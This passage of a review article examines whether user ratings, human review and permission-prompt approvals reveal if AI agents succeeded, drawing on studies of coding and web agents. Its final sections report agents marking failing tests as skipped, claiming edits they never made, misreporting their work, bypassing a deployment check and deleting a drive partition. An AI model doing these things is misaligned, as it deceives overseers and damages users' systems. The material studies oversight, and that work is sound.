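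To make use of the other sessions, the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features, including the tone of the user's messages, the kind of task and whether the agent pushed code (uploaded its changes to a shared repository). The best model's predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29. Language models that read the whole session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23. The most useful features were the user's tone and code pushes, so the ratings seem to be somewhat connected to finished work.

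The predictions then adjust the average rating for each version of the agent:

adjusted average = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

If the model's predicted ratings are lower for the unrated sessions than for the rated ones, the estimate falls. The factor λ sets the size of this correction, which is larger when the predictions track the real ratings closely. The correction can't remove the bias that arises if users who leave ratings differ from other users in ways the features don't capture. This bias matters less when comparing two versions of the agent, as long as similar people rate both.

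Chen and colleagues report that this narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%, which is surprising for such weak predictions. With far more unrated sessions than rated ones, a correlation of r should shrink an interval to about √(1 − r²) of its original width. A correlation of 0.29 should therefore narrow it by only about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The predictions may have fitted the ratings in these comparisons unusually well. That could happen if the model's training data included some of the same ratings, in which case the intervals would be too narrow. Some of the conclusions depend on the narrower intervals. On real ratings alone, the interval for the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from −3.95% to 11.78%, which includes zero. With the predictions added, it ran from 1.99% to 8.06%.

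### When users and benchmarks disagree

The platform also compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5, assigning a model at random to each new conversation. Users' ratings were 7.8% lower for GPT-5, although it did better on six of seven related benchmarks. The table shows how GPT-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4 on each type of task.

| Type of task | GPT-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4: user ratings | GPT-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4: benchmark |
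|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing continuous integration (automated builds and tests) | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Deep research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Users and benchmarks ranked the models in opposite order on three of the seven types, most clearly on writing code from scratch. But the results for a single type are noisy, since some subsets contain as few as 35 ratings. The interval for the two Claude models came from about 150 real ratings per model. Judging by that interval, 35 ratings per model would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Only the differences for continuous integration and code from scratch are larger than that.

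Chen and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the two columns, giving −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. However, the seven pairs of published figures give about +0.30. Leaving out the pair for continuous integration changes this to about −0.35, so there are too few data to show whether users' preferences and benchmark results are correlated across types of task.

The overall reversal is better supported. It shows that a benchmark ranking can differ from users' ranking, but not that users approved of failed work. Benchmark tasks are mostly well specified, and the agent completes them alone. Users brought their own tasks and sent a median of ten messages per session, so an agent that works well alone could do worse when it has to find out what someone wants. Nobody checked whether the rated sessions achieved the users' goals, so GPT-5 may have succeeded more often but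 annoyed people, or it may have succeeded less often on their tasks.

Users' behaviour gives some support to the second possibility. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes, which the researchers interpret as people giving up. If users had sent fewer messages because the agent needed less correction, they would probably have pushed code at least as often. If people did give up more often, their lower ratings were a better guide to success on their tasks than the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture the quality of the work and suggest also measuring whether the agent resolved the issue.

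### Clarifying questions

A turn can help the task without producing any of the result. Suppose the programmer with the discount bug asks for a fix, and the agent asks whether the mobile checkout uses the same code. The question could prevent the failure, but it contains no fix, so an immediate edit to the desktop checkout would look more helpful to someone who rates only that turn.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in training, where the reward usually depends only on the model's next reply. In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote the function immediately, but its code also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The user corrected it, but the final code was still wrong. The other model first asked about the choices it had to make, and its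 final code passed every test.

The researchers compared several ways of scoring the two first replies. A language model judging helpfulness rated the immediate code higher because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero for task success, since one contained wrong code and the other contained none. The reply that asked a question scored far higher than the code only when the score included the next two or three turns.

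*CollabLLM* trains a model by rewarding each reply according to how the conversation goes afterward. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times. The reply's reward is the average score of those conversations, which combines task success and how engaging the conversation was, with a penalty for length. Asking a question can therefore raise the reward by leading to a better answer, but the penalty grows if the conversation gets longer.

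The gains were modest in absolute terms. With a simulated user, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model) solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the same model without the training but with instructions to ask questions. On mathematics problems, the trained version solved 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. The training also made the model ask more needless questions. In a separate test where the user's questions were unambiguous, it answered directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original.

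Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of the models over at least eight turns, rating the interaction every three turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the trained model rose. So people didn't mark the model down for asking questions, at least when each rating covered several turns and they could see where the questions had led. The evidence that questions lower ratings comes from a language model scoring a single reply. Participants rated the quality of the documents themselves, so the study doesn't show whether the documents were better by any independent standard.

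### Ratings and checked answers in the same sessions

A direct test needs user ratings and a checked result from the same sessions. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Programmers used GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, to judge whether a health-records program met requirements drawn from a US privacy law. Ordinary software tests can't settle such requirements. For example, the system must "ensure the integrity" of patient data. For each requirement, the programmers rated their agreement with the agent's verdict, its reasoning and the places in the code it cited. Two experts had independently worked out the right answers and resolved their differences. After the researchers removed low-quality responses, 34 conversations with 406 turns remained.

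Participants agreed with 91% to 94% of the agent's answers, but those answers often differed from the experts'. The agent's F1 score was 0.38 on the verdict, which had four levels from "satisfied" to "denied", and 0.20 on code locations. F1 combines the share of the agent's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found, and a perfect score is 1. One participant strongly agreed with an answer that cited the code for resetting passwords, although the requirement was about creating them.

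These averages limit how much more often participants could have agreed with right verdicts than with wrong ones, but they don't show whether participants did so. The agent's average recall over the four levels was 42%, so suppose that approximately 42% of its verdicts were right. Even if participants agreed with every right verdict, an agreement rate of 91% means that they also agreed with at least 49 of every 58 wrong ones, a false approval rate of about 84%. The likelihood ratio of agreement would then be at most 1.2, and agreement would raise the chance that a verdict was right from 42% to at most 46%. Participants would look better under a more lenient comparison that accepted "weakly satisfied" in place of "satisfied".

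The researchers also fitted the *PARADISE* formula to 32 of the conversations. The fitting procedure removed task success (p = 0.134), leaving three measures of how the agent conducted the conversation, including the length of its replies. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that whether the agent was right did not predict satisfaction. That conclusion is too strong for 32 conversations and 21 candidate predictors, especially since task success was the last predictor removed. The agreement rates are better evidence that users missed errors, but they concern answers about existing code. Users may have more chances to notice errors when an agent changes the code over several turns.

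## Can people tell from an agent's steps that its result is wrong?

People often can't tell. In experiments with web agents, coding agents and everyday assistants, they accepted roughly a third to two thirds of the wrong results, even though most of them could review everything the agent had done. They were better at noticing when an agent was stuck or had visibly broken something, and their help could then raise the success rate considerably.

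### Working alongside a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. All three used Magentic-UI, a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. According to *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the agent first shows the user a plan, which she can edit and must accept. While the agent works, she can read a description of each action, watch the browser and take over at any time. The agent also asks for her approval before high-stakes actions, such as making a payment.

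In the first study, participants used the agent to run three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in an online cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could change the plan, intervene and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. The researchers marked generously. Of the five recipe lists they accepted, only one was fully correct.

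The pizza order was probably the easiest result to check, because the cart shows what is in it. But the one participant who got it wrong believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items, when the cart held only two. On the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section. On the aquarium task, it couldn't find the youth price in six attempts and used an estimate instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

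Participants also didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website for the aquarium prices, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another knew that a recipe was missing but was content with the five the agent had found. For that user, the run may well have been a success, however the researchers labeled it. The study didn't include a comparison with the agent working alone, so it can't show whether participants improved the results. It does show that many errors went uncorrected even though people had ample opportunity to catch them.

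### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants complained that the record of the agent's actions was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried replacing it with a summary. In the second study, 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished runs as if they were coming back to a task they had left running. They saw one of three summaries, which the researchers had made by hand:

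- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots
- a list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made (for example, that the family would not bring guests to the museum)

Participants still had the full record next to the summary. When asked whether the result was correct, they answered "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm".

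| Summary | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

With every summary, participants were much better at recognising right results than wrong ones. Suppose they approved every wrong result they misjudged. Approval would then be about 1.5 times as likely for a right result as for a wrong one with the flowchart (0.92 ÷ 0.61), and 2.9 times as likely with the list (1.00 ÷ 0.35). If half of all results were right, an approved result would have a 60% chance of being right with the flowchart and a 74% chance with the list.

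The difference between the summaries is less certain than the percentages suggest, because each percentage is based on only 23 judgments. Participants were correct in 9 of them with the flowchart and 15 with the list. Each summary was also used for a different set of three tasks, so the errors shown with the list may have been easier to find. Participants spent about a third longer with the list than with the flowchart and opened the full record twice as often, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the layout.

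During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer for some tasks, and counted it as correct for those. They did this for one of the two wrong results shown with the flowchart, one of the two shown with the list, and both shown with the linked explanation. This can't easily explain the gap between the flowchart and the list, but it may have made the linked explanation look more effective than it was.

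### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants approved a wrong result, they most often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another believed the answer because the steps seemed logical.

Participants also found real errors by looking at the agent's process. One correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the people who wrote the reviews had children, which the question required. But Fan and colleagues found that sensible steps were also common in failed runs on BFCL, so such steps are weak evidence of success.

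A view of the process makes this worse when it shows which steps the agent chose but not how well the agent carried them out. Suppose an agent has to find hikes that at least three families recommend. A flowchart box labelled "read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent found three families or miscounted two as three. The reader can see that reading reviews was the right step, and may take that as a sign that the agent did it properly. One participant said that the flowchart would reveal an error only if "the overall assumption is incorrect".

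The full record contains the missing detail, but it is hard to find among everything else. Neither the record nor a flowchart shows what the agent left out, such as a page it never opened or a source that would have contradicted its answer. Participants wanted to know about these omissions and about information the agent had looked for but not found. Visible evidence could also reassure participants too much. One approved a wrong result because the summary showed support for every criterion that participant thought of.

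A list of requirements is based on the question rather than on what the agent did, so a requirement that nobody checked can appear as an empty box, which may be why the list helped. But participants found the list harder to follow without an account of what the agent did. The ticks could also be wrong, because the researchers ticked a box even if the agent had mistakenly recorded that it met the requirement.

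### A faster interface with as many false approvals

Participants in the second study preferred the list of requirements overall, but those who were also asked which display would best help them check a result ranked the full record highest on average. The third study compared the full record with a new interface that added requirements and assumptions to that record. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the passages and screenshots that supported it.

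Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with each interface. Half of the results were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, had about five minutes per task, and had to answer "yes" or "no". Overall accuracy was 73% with the full record and 77% with the new interface, a difference too small to mean much. We can also calculate from the published averages how many correct and how many wrong results participants approved.

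| | Full record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right results approved | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong results approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when approving a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants approved 46% of wrong results with either interface. The new interface improved accuracy only because participants no longer rejected any right results. Approval raised the chance that a result was right from 50% to 67% with the full record (a likelihood ratio of 2.0) and to 69% with the new interface (a likelihood ratio of 2.2).

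Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds on average instead of 271. The confidence interval includes no difference, so even the gain in speed is uncertain.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the full record, participants were clearly less confident when they approved a wrong result than when they approved a right one, so their hesitation carried some information. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. There were only 11 false approvals per interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. If the effect is real, though, the new interface removed a useful warning. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green tick marks contributed to it. (Other features of an agent's presentation, such as its length and tone, can also influence people's judgments.)

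Participants often checked the parts where errors were easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many repeated the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life. People outside the laboratory might therefore approve more wrong results than these participants.

### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among people working with a coding agent. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For another two, it wrote code that failed the supplied tests and included a comment pointing out the problem. For the remaining two, it introduced a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could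 read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They judged finished code rather than approving the agent's steps one at a time.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable data. For 34 of the 43 defects that remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

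The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. In one task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a gym member's bill, and 9 of 12 participants fixed this. In another, the agent was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 of 12 fixed this.

The researchers traced what participants did before handing over code with a silent defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the supplied tests. In 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined something that could go wrong with that particular task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

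The refund defect shows how the two kinds of check differ. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example does not. In five cases, participants saw the revealing output but missed what it meant. Altogether, they missed the defect in about 39 of the 71 cases, a false approval rate of 55%.

The time participants spent on a task predicted success better than their confidence did. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so time doesn't measure only how carefully they checked. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked also predicted success somewhat, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. Programming skill seemed to matter too. The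 seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. One success may be enough to restore a user's trust. But the 9% figure comes from only six people, and participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat the effect as suggestive.

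Learning the actual outcomes may help more. Halfway through, participants saw which of their first three solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% after. They made extra checks as often as before, but chose them better and understood the results better. Practice alone could have produced some of this improvement. Their confidence stayed about as high as before, even though many had just learned that they had been wrong.

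### Judging plans and actions in advance

The people in the studies above could see what the agent had produced before they accepted it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) also collected foresight judgments, from 248 participants recruited on Prolific. An agent based on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, carried out six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. It wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action.

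The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group left everything to the agent. Another could edit the plans but had no control over the actions. A third had to accept the plans but reviewed each action, and could click "Proceed", give feedback or specify a different action. The fourth group could both edit the plans and review the actions. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome and, once the agent had finished, whether they trusted the execution.

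Three of the tasks started with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. These are the results for the 63 people who left everything to the agent.

| Task | Original plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
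| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so the likelihood ratio of their trust for a sound plan was about 1. Their trust predicted the outcome no better. More people trusted the currency plan, which never worked, than the credit card plan, which usually did. He et al. attribute this to how plausible the plans looked, since they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for.

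The two tasks that almost always failed did so for different reasons. The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. A reader could spot this in the plan, but only by remembering that limit from the tutorial. The plan for the trip to Japan had no such fault. The agent then usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the user's request, so nobody could have found the error by reading the plan.

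Approving each action helped on the Japan trip task, where participants could reject the unsuitable itinerary. Success rose from 6% to 23%, which is still low for an error that contradicted the request. On the currency task, approving actions made no difference because participants couldn't add the missing transaction once the plan was fixed. They could still have recognised that the result was wrong, but 56% of those who approved the actions trusted it, about the same as the 52% who left everything to the agent.

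| Participant's role | Average success over the six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Approving actions | 53% |
| Editing plans | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

None of these differences in the averages is statistically significant. The averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%, because a few participants split the faulty step in two. But participants also damaged correct plans. When they could edit the plan, success on the alarm task fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

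Taking part made people less confident but did not help them tell right results from wrong ones. In all four groups, participants judged the execution correctly about 65% of the time, either by trusting a right result or by distrusting a wrong one. In the third Microsoft study, the new interface made participants more confident, but they were no better at detecting errors.

### When human help raises the success rate

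Other studies have found that agents succeed far more often with a person's help. In *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a web agent shows each planned action and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do part of the task, and hand control back. The researchers tested the system on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites.

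| Who did the task | Success rate | Steps taken by the person | Steps taken by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only about one step in seven, yet the success rate nearly doubled. The six-percentage-point advantage over a person working alone is much less certain, since it amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. With the small Llama model, the person took almost half of the steps and still succeeded slightly less often than without the agent, so most of the improvement probably came from the person's own steps.

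The people who helped were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well and were presumably paying close attention. The study's measure of success may also have hidden some errors. The agent declared at the end whether it had succeeded, and the user could overrule it. If both missed an error, the run counted as a success.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite similar improvements with Magentic-UI and with Collaborative Gym, a benchmark in which agents work with real or simulated users. In Collaborative Gym, working together improved performance with both kinds of user, although 65% of the cases with real users contained communication errors. Mozannar and colleagues tested the benefit of interacting with Magentic-UI on GAIA, using simulated users. A simulated user can show how useful good help would be, but not how often a real person would notice that the agent needs it.

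These gains are compatible with the high rates of false approval, mainly because some failures are much easier to see than others. Huq and colleagues report that people often stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the list of customers to look for an order. Users can recognise both problems without knowing the right answer, but they would see no such sign that a ticket price was estimated or that the code handles refunds incorrectly.

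How much a user improves an agent's results depends on how the agent fails as well as on how carefully she checks. Suppose an agent working alone succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, visibly gets stuck in 40, and delivers a plausible but wrong result in 10. A user who rescues all the stuck runs, and finds and fixes four of the wrong results, raises the number of successes to 94. She nearly doubles the success rate but approves 60% of the wrong results. If the agent instead gets stuck in only 10 runs and delivers a plausible but wrong result in 40, the same user with the same skill raises the number of successes to 76 and approves 24 wrong results.

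People can also help an agent without finding errors. Mozannar and colleagues describe a user who wants a charger for her laptop and knows that only the manufacturer's website officially sells it. By changing the plan, she can prevent a failure that she might not have noticed afterwards. She can also solve a captcha that blocks the agent, or choose a substitute for a product that has sold out. Magentic-UI asks for this kind of help when it needs the task clarified or its own attempts have failed, so the user doesn't have to notice the problem herself. If an agent instead guesses a missing price and carries on without asking, she does have to notice.

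## What does approving a permission prompt say about the outcome?

A user's approval of a permission prompt is very weak evidence that the task will succeed. Users are deciding whether an action is acceptable, not whether it will help, and they almost always approve. Refusals and interruptions are probably more informative, but the data linking them to outcomes are indirect.

### What a prompt asks

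Permission prompts are meant to stop an agent from doing damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the company's coding agent asked by default for approval before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, need no approval. The user sees the proposed action and can approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind. She can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance, or turn the prompts off. Agents that operate a browser may ask less often, as Magentic-UI does.

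Under Claude Code's defaults, only two of the five steps in the discount-code example would trigger a prompt: changing the function and running the tests. Both are harmless and within the request, so the programmer has no reason to reject them. The missing fix to the mobile checkout triggers no prompt, because the agent never proposes it.

An action can also help the task and still deserve a refusal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. That might have completed the deployment, but it could also have harmed shared infrastructure. A user who refuses such an action isn't predicting that the task will fail.

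### Approval and interruption rates

Most of the published rates are for Claude Code. They come from two Anthropic publications, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs.

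| What users did | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Rejected a plan that the agent presented for approval | 39% of plans | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Started with permission prompts turned off | 25% of interactive sessions | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Let the agent approve all its own actions | About 20% of sessions for newer users, over 40% after 750 sessions | Anthropic, February 2026 |
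| Interrupted the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced users | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Interrupted the agent | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Objected after the agent had finished a turn | 45.7% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |

A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly that share, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But users do reject plans. A plan shows how the agent intends to do the whole task, so users can compare it with what they want, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

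The rates also depend on which actions still trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered Python or similar interpreters, which can run almost anything. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in 87% of the agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so runs that people supervise closely may succeed more often because their tasks are easier.

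### Why near-constant approval predicts little

Suppose a user approves 90 of 100 runs, and 60 of the 100 succeed. Even if all 10 rejected runs fail, 30 of the 90 approved runs also fail. Approved runs therefore succeed at most 67% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs.

The correlation between approval and success has a ceiling for the same reason. Let *a* be the share of runs approved, *s* the share that succeed, and *b* the share that are both approved and successful. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is:

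r = (b − a × s) ÷ √(a × (1 − a) × s × (1 − s))

When *a* is at least as large as *s*, the largest possible value of *b* is *s*, which means that the user approves every successful run. Substituting *s* for *b* gives:

maximum r = √(s × (1 − a) ÷ (a × (1 − s)))

With 90% approval and 60% success, the correlation between approval and success can be at most √(0.06 ÷ 0.36), or about 0.41. With 97% approval, the maximum falls to about 0.22, and the chance of success given approval is at most 62%, compared with 60% overall.

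Anthropic's 97% is the approval rate for single prompts, but a run can contain many. If a run had 20 prompts, each with an independent 97% chance of approval, the user would approve all of them in about 54% of runs. The correlation between approving every prompt and success could then be as high as about 0.89. Real refusals probably cluster in certain sessions, so the share of fully approved runs is likely to be higher than 54%. The low ceiling on the correlation therefore applies to single approvals, and to whole runs only if users approve every prompt in nearly all runs.

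The ceiling also doesn't depend on how well the user judges. In the example with 100 runs, her ten rejections predict failure perfectly, but they are too few to produce a high correlation.

### Habituation

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic tested for this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

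143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Habituation can't be the whole explanation, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at risk. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between sessions, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

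If the testers' behaviour is typical, approval doesn't even show that a command is safe. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of those and 3% of harmless ones, an approved command still has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. A refused command has a 4.4% chance, so a refusal is more informative, although most refused commands would still be harmless.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Seriously harmful actions can therefore still occur under manual approval, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of auto mode, because flagged sessions aren't typical and people may choose different modes for different work.

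### Are refusals and interruptions more informative?

Rare objections could predict failure well even though approvals predict almost nothing. An interruption may predict failure especially well when it comes from an experienced user, who lets the agent work without prompts and steps in only when something looks wrong.

But people interrupt for many reasons. When Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 14% of the interruptions were not complaints, since 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone and another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves.

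Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. One of the two most common problems was that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. This doesn't show how often interrupted sessions fail, because the researchers read only the lowest-rated sessions. The model also saw the interruptions when it rated the sessions, so they may have lowered the ratings.

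Ordinary objections are too common to be a reliable sign of failure. Users objected after almost half of all turns, yet 87.5% of sessions were rated at least 50. The sample also excludes some of the clearest rejections, because a user who abandons all of the agent's work never publishes the log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 30% of the total and each scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 51.2.

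Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript, judged whether the user had achieved the goal, and looked for signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and objections from the user. It also rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed code.

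Users rated as novices achieved verified success in 15% of all sessions, but in only 4% of sessions that ran into trouble. Dividing the odds of success in troubled sessions by the odds in all sessions gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.24. Trouble was a weaker sign of failure when partial successes also counted. By that measure, novices succeeded in 77% of all sessions and 60% of troubled ones. Users with at least intermediate knowledge succeeded in 91–92% of all sessions and 80–81% of troubled ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.4.

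Trouble makes success less likely, but most troubled sessions still achieve at least part of the goal. It is unclear how much users' objections contribute to the lower success rate, because the report counts them together with failed tests and errors. The model also treated a tendency to correct the agent as a sign of expertise, and experts succeeded more often. The same correction could therefore count as evidence both of trouble and of a user who was likely to succeed.

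Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so these trends don't show whether a session with more interventions is more likely to fail.

Users who object to a step can also prevent the failure they foresee. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, calls that presented the agent's plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Suppose users interrupt ten runs at this point, all ten plans would have failed, and the users' corrections rescue eight of them. The users correctly identified a bad plan every time, yet 80% of the interrupted runs succeed.

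*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rescues are hard to observe. The study covered 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. Only 9.33% of these episodes had a resolution visible in the log, and in 91.49% of the resolved episodes the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. The other problems may have remained, or the developers may have fixed them outside the chat. A direct test would need to compare the results of sessions with and without a refusal, on tasks of similar difficulty.

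### Failures that approval misses

Two studies of failures reported by users or the press help explain why a run can go wrong despite approval. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent not behaving as its user expected. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, several of which would be hard to catch by approving one action at a time.

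| Reported failure | Why approving actions may not catch it |
|---|---|
| The agent departs from a plan that the user approved | Each action can look acceptable without the plan next to it |
| The agent makes failing tests "pass" by marking them to be skipped | The prompt shows an ordinary edit to a file |
| The agent keeps working without making progress | Each repetition is harmless |
| The agent claims to have updated a file that it didn't change | There is no action to approve |
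| The agent stops before the task is finished | There is no action to approve |

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents also misreported what they had done in 22.58% of the episodes. A user who relies on such a report may approve the next action for the wrong reason.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In one incident, a coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the error reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. In another, an agent clearing one project's cache deleted an entire drive partition. To prevent either failure at a permission prompt, a user would have had to work out what the code or command would do, not just recognise that it belonged to the task.

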